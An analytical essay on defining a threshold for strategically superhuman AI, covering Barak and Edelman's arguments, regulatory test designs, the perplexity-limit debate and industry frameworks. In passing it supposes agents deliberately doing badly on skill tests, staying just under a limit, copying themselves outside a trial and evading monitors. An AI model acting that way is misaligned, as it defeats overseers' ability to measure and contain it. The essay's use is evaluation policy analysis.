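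*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, the 2025 post on LessWrong, makes strategy the whole test. It proposes watching for strategically superhuman agents, which would outdo even the most capable human groups at strategy in the real world. At present, it suggests, this takes at least three things:

- predicting the world, especially individual people and groups
- social skills, such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions
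- planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting the plans as circumstances change

An agent with these abilities could be dangerous even if it lacked many others. For example, it wouldn't need to solve a Rubik's Cube itself, because it could pay or persuade someone to do it. According to the post, AI agents would not pose an existential risk until they matched people at strategy, but probably would soon afterwards. After that, people would be safe only if the agents' goals were compatible with human interests or if people could accurately judge and limit what the agents could do.

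Comparing AI with groups sets a higher bar than Carlsmith's comparison with the best humans. Suppose ten advisers each have an independent 20% chance of spotting the flaw in a plan. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 89%. An AI with a 50% chance would be more likely to spot the flaw than any single adviser, but much less likely than the group.

The post's author concedes that the milestone is as vague as "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", and hopes to make it more precise. It is vague partly because the definition combines skill with resources. When a commenter objected that an agent on a laptop with little money would be harmless, the author agreed that it would not count, because its actions couldn't rival those of the most capable human groups. The same software could therefore cross the threshold overnight if someone gave it access to $10 billion.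 A developer can test the software before release, but can't test how much money and access every future user will provide.

### A bar that moves

Another commenter pointed out that people get better at strategy with AI's help. If the threshold is set by the best groups of humans *using AI*, it will rise as AI improves, and AI might never cross it, however powerful AI becomes.

The post's author replied that human strategic capacity has always changed, for instance when crowdfunding made new kinds of cooperation possible. The author accepted that people might in principle stay ahead of AI, but doubted it because AI agents could use most of the same aids, though not brain implants or genetic enhancement.

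The objection is more serious than this exchange suggests. If a board of directors asks an AI what to do and approves every answer, the AI can't beat the board at strategy, because the board's decisions are the AI's own. A test against AI-assisted humans would therefore find no superhuman agent, even though the directors have already handed over control of the company. A fixed bar, such as the best groups of 2025 with the tools they had then, would avoid this problem, but it would be a worse guide to who would win a real conflict, since the people involved would have newer tools. A workable threshold has to specify which tools the human side may use.

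### The case that strategy is the wrong thing to fear

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that AI won't gain a decisive advantage in strategy. They divide goals into short-term ones, whose results people can judge on their own merits, and long-term ones, whose success nobody can judge confidently until the plan is complete. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can check how much weight it will bear before anyone builds it. Setting a company's direction for the next decade is a long-term goal.

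Barak and Edelman's argument has three main steps. First, the real world is chaotic, so the further ahead a plan reaches, the less extra reasoning improves it. Complex weather models, for example, are far better than simple ones over a few days, but the advantage disappears in longer forecasts. Second, the Swedish conscription scores show that leaders don't come from the top 0.1% of the population for intelligence, as they would if processing information faster and better were the key to leadership. Third, an AI with long-term goals would have to compete with people who had their own AI tools. Barak and Edelman imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a company run entirely by AI, and they think the AI-run company would have little or no advantage.

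If they are right, a threshold based on strategic skill would measure the wrong ability. An AI engineer or hacker would be much more useful, and so potentially more dangerous, than an AI chief executive.

### Does chaos limit strategists?

People can't forecast most political and economic events decades ahead, although specialists have done fairly well with nuclear proliferation. But a strategist doesn't have to foresee the whole path. A ship's captain who gets a slightly better five-day forecast every morning will have a better crossing, even though nobody can predict the weather for the whole voyage.

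Small advantages can also accumulate. Suppose one of two rival companies makes slightly better decisions, so its sales grow by an average of 1 percentage point a quarter more than its rival's. Luck moves the gap by about 5 points a quarter in either direction. After one quarter, the better company has a 58% chance of being ahead. After 25 quarters the chance is 84%, and after 100 quarters it is 98%, even if nobody at the company forecasts more than three months ahead. This is because the advantage grows in proportion to the number of quarters, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

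Chaos matters more when a decision is hard to reverse, as when a government starts a war or a company spends ten years building a factory, because neither can correct its course every quarter. The calculation also assumes that the rival never catches up. If the rival could buy the same AI adviser, the 1-point advantage might disappear, so the first step of Barak and Edelman's argument depends heavily on the third.

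They also argue that chaos makes long-term strategy hard to teach. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and is rewarded for doing it well. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a model will get through 100 actions 37% of the time, but through 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 attempts. It would hardly ever receive the final reward, so it would learn very little. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding intermediate results, such as monthly profits. This is easiest in a simulation, which they can restart after every bankruptcy, but skill in a simulated business may not carry over to a real one.

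### Beyond the human range

The second step relies on the fact that leaders aren't exceptionally intelligent. As the Swedish data showed, a profession's average score partly reflects how people enter it, so the score is a poor guide to how useful intelligence is in the job.

Barak and Edelman address the objection that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives. They think it implausible that companies would keep passing up such an easy improvement, given how much chief executives earn. This argument would be persuasive if boards could tell which executives were best, but it takes many years of results to distinguish a good executive from a lucky one, so boards could pass over cleverer candidates for a long time.

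Even a perfect study of human leaders would cover only a narrow range of ability. Within that range, differences in skill might barely affect outcomes because all leaders face the same constraints. A much more intelligent AI might escape those constraints or be held back by them too, and there is no way to tell which from data on humans.

AI could also have advantages that don't appear in intelligence scores. The hardest-working chief executives work about 100 hours a week, while a thousand copies of an AI agent running without a break would work 168,000. The copies could attend every meeting and read every contract, and they would not need bonuses to keep them working towards the same goal. Their similarity would help them carry out a plan, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they would be less useful than a thousand independent advisers for finding flaws in it.

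Barak and Edelman argue that humanity's achievements have depended less on individual brilliance than on language, printing and the internet, which let large numbers of people combine what they know. If they are right, a system that can copy itself and share information instantly has an important advantage, even if each copy is no cleverer than a person.

They are also sceptical about manipulation, which they compare to trying to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because although owners rarely persuade dogs by argument, they can swap the bone for meat, and they decide where the dog lives and what it eats.

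### Can people with AI tools keep up?

This is the most important step, and the evidence on it is mixed. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of humans and computers beat computers alone at chess tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the AI system AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the humans no longer added anything. Similarly, in the Kickstarter study, combining the best investor's ranking with the best AI model's produced a less accurate ranking than the model's alone.

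Neither case settles the question for strategy. Chess has complete information and fixed rules, and the investors judged short summaries. A human executive may know things that aren't in any document, such as which supplier is about to retire. She may also have the legal authority to sign a contract, or the trust of people who would refuse to deal with a machine.

Barak and Edelman give another reason to think people can benefit from AI without giving up control. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so an AI could explain its plan to a less capable person, who would then decide. This works well for bridges and software. But by Barak and Edelman's own definition, nobody can confidently judge a long-term strategy until it has been tried. People would therefore find an AI's advice hardest to check in the kind of work where the argument depends on them staying in charge.

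Barak and Edelman reply that a sensible board would refuse to follow such advice blindly. That may be true, but a board whose competitors followed it and prospered would come under pressure to do the same. A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs a large advantage in only one kind of strategy, while the argument has to rule out such an advantage in every kind. This objection overstates what Barak and Edelman must show, since a large advantage in one market need not give an AI power over anything else. Still, their argument gives more reason to doubt that AI will have a strategic advantage than to be confident that it won't.

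### Three ways to write a threshold

A regulator who wanted a threshold anyway could compare AI with human strategists as a whole, set separate limits on the abilities that make up strategy, or set limits on what an agent achieves in a trial.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out requirements for a rule that would limit the computing power companies spend on improving AI. Two of them also apply to a danger threshold. It should still work when companies adjust or relabel their activities to avoid it, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it. A danger threshold also has to give warning before the harm happens.

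Suppose that a developer has built an agent to run freight companies and wants to know whether it crosses the threshold.

An overall comparison might have the agent compete against experienced management teams in a simulated freight market. If its true win rate is 60%, the developer needs about 190 contests for an 80% chance of showing that it is better than the teams. That is feasible in a simulation but impractical with real companies, where each contest would take years. The developer also has to find the best management teams, and research on chief executives offers no reliable way to do that. If the teams can use the same AI model as an adviser, the agent's win rate might fall to 50%, which is below the threshold, and experts could argue indefinitely about whether to count the result with or without the adviser.

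The developer could test forecasting, persuasion and planning separately and set a limit for each. Suppose the agent outperforms 99% of professionals at forecasting, 95% at persuasion and 60% at planning, and each limit is 90%. If exceeding one limit is enough, the agent crosses the threshold. But AI systems already match the best human forecasters, so this rule would also put systems that could never run a company above the threshold. If the agent has to exceed all three limits, it stays below the threshold, although it might hire a good planner to make up for its weaker planning.

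If each of three tests has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a rule that flags an agent on any one test will flag 14% of harmless agents. If each test has an independent 10% chance of missing a real ability, a rule that requires all three will miss 27% of the agents it should catch.

To set a limit on outcomes, the developer could give the agent $100,000 and a year in a closely supervised trial, and stop if it triples the money. This avoids deciding which abilities matter. But a skilled agent might triple its money only one time in ten, in which case a single trial would usually miss it. Ten trials would have a 65% chance of catching it, and 22 trials a 90% chance. An agent that gambled on fuel prices might also triple its money by luck. Success with $100,000 is weak evidence of what the agent would do with $10 billion. An agent that knew about the limit could also stay just below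 it.

A limit on unauthorised gains would be easier to apply, because the developer could recognise a breach from a single case, without statistics. For example, the agent might open a bank account that nobody approved or copy itself to a computer outside the trial. But such a limit detects disobedience rather than skill, so a very capable agent that behaved well throughout the trial would pass.

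| Form of threshold | Result for the freight agent | Can the developer measure it before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall comparison | Above against unaided teams, level with aided ones | Only in simulations |
| Separate limits, any one enough | Above | Yes, with existing kinds of tests |
| Separate limits, all required | Below | Yes, with existing kinds of tests |
| Profit in a trial | Depends on luck and the number of trials | Partly, on a small scale |
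| Unauthorised gains in a trial | Below unless it breaks the rules | Yes, if containment holds |

Separate limits for each ability are the most practical, provided that a high score on one leads to closer testing rather than an automatic ban. Trials are a useful addition because they can reveal combinations of abilities that nobody thought to test. The overall comparison is closest to what the post's author cares about, but it is the hardest to apply. An agent could deliberately do badly on any of the skill tests.

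### Why human correlations may not hold in AI

An employer can learn a lot about a person from a short test because many human abilities are correlated. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, people who score three standard deviations above the mean on one will average about 1.5 above the mean on the other. AI tests may not support the same inference, so a moderate forecasting score, for example, may not be a sign of moderate skill at negotiation.

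People's abilities are correlated partly because they have similar brains, go to school and spend decades among other people. A developer can train a model on millions of programming problems without any practice at negotiation, which will raise its programming score but may hardly change its negotiating skill. A threshold that used programming as a proxy would then give a false alarm. If the developer trained the model mainly to negotiate, the same threshold would miss the danger. Past correlations between the two abilities across many models would not justify the proxy, because they might only reflect the models' size and age.

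It is just as risky to assume that an AI's strategic skill will be confined to one field. There is little evidence that human strategic skill transfers between distant fields, but one reason may be that people have limited time. Someone who spends 30 years learning to command an army can't spend that time learning to run a bank. A developer can train one model to do both, so an AI could become good at many kinds of strategy even if no single ability underlies them.

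### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a single yardstick that is much easier to calculate than any test of strategy. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their error at this is the pretraining loss:

loss = −average of ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

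Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict. To predict the next move in the record of a chess game, for example, a model has to learn something about chess. He proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and acknowledges that developers may not be testing for them. This is a good argument for a general measure, because strategic skill might appear before anyone has a reliable test for it, and a limit on loss would still apply.

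Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, so this threshold would move too. Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They back perplexity as the measure, but perplexity alone can't show how far a model is ahead of people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

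Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average loss. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. The one that divides it into 1,300 tokens has an average loss of 0.92, while the one that uses 1,700 tokens has an average of 0.71 and seems to have almost reached Pachocki's window. Developers could fix this by all using the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful even without a fix, because a company's own models are still comparable with one another.

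In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises a more basic objection. He calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures he used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

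| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

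Someone who wanted an agent to run freight companies would probably start with an existing model and train it with reinforcement learning in simulated businesses. That training could greatly improve the agent's strategic skill without changing its pretraining loss.

Kaplan raised two other objections, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

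These objections are decisive against a limit on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. Kaplan also favours combining measures. Faisal reports that Kaplan would track capability after all training is complete, whether models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies to check the figures.

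The capability score is also a limited guide to strategic skill. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that places models and benchmarks on one scale using item response theory, the kind of model behind the adaptive tests for forecasters. The index can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, but this works only to the extent that a model's results on some tasks predict its results on others. An agent with an exceptional talent for building coalitions could still get an ordinary overall score on an index made up mostly of mathematics and programming, because that talent would add little to its score.

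### What companies and lawmakers measure

Company safety frameworks mostly set limits on particular abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It listed long-range autonomy only as a subject for further research and no longer tracked persuasion. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, as well as whether a model could reason well enough to undermine human control. Both frameworks included parts of strategic skill, but neither had a threshold for strategic skill as a whole.

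In 2026 much of the attention moved to AI's role in building better AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An AI can speed up research without being good at politics or business, though faster research could produce an AI that is.

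Even this narrower ability is hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Outside evaluators saw confidential evidence from Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and it included most of what METR had found most informative. Progress in AI research at least leaves records inside a company, such as experiments and training runs. A threshold for strategic skill would have to rely on even more ambiguous evidence.

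The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising among the capabilities developers should consider when they look for serious risks, but it sets no level at which those abilities become unacceptable. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight, which are procedures rather than abilities.

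California's law on frontier AI, also from 2025, defines catastrophic risk mainly by outcomes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Faisal and 凤凰网 both report that Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable. If those reports are right, the law's definition of a frontier model would exclude most of them.
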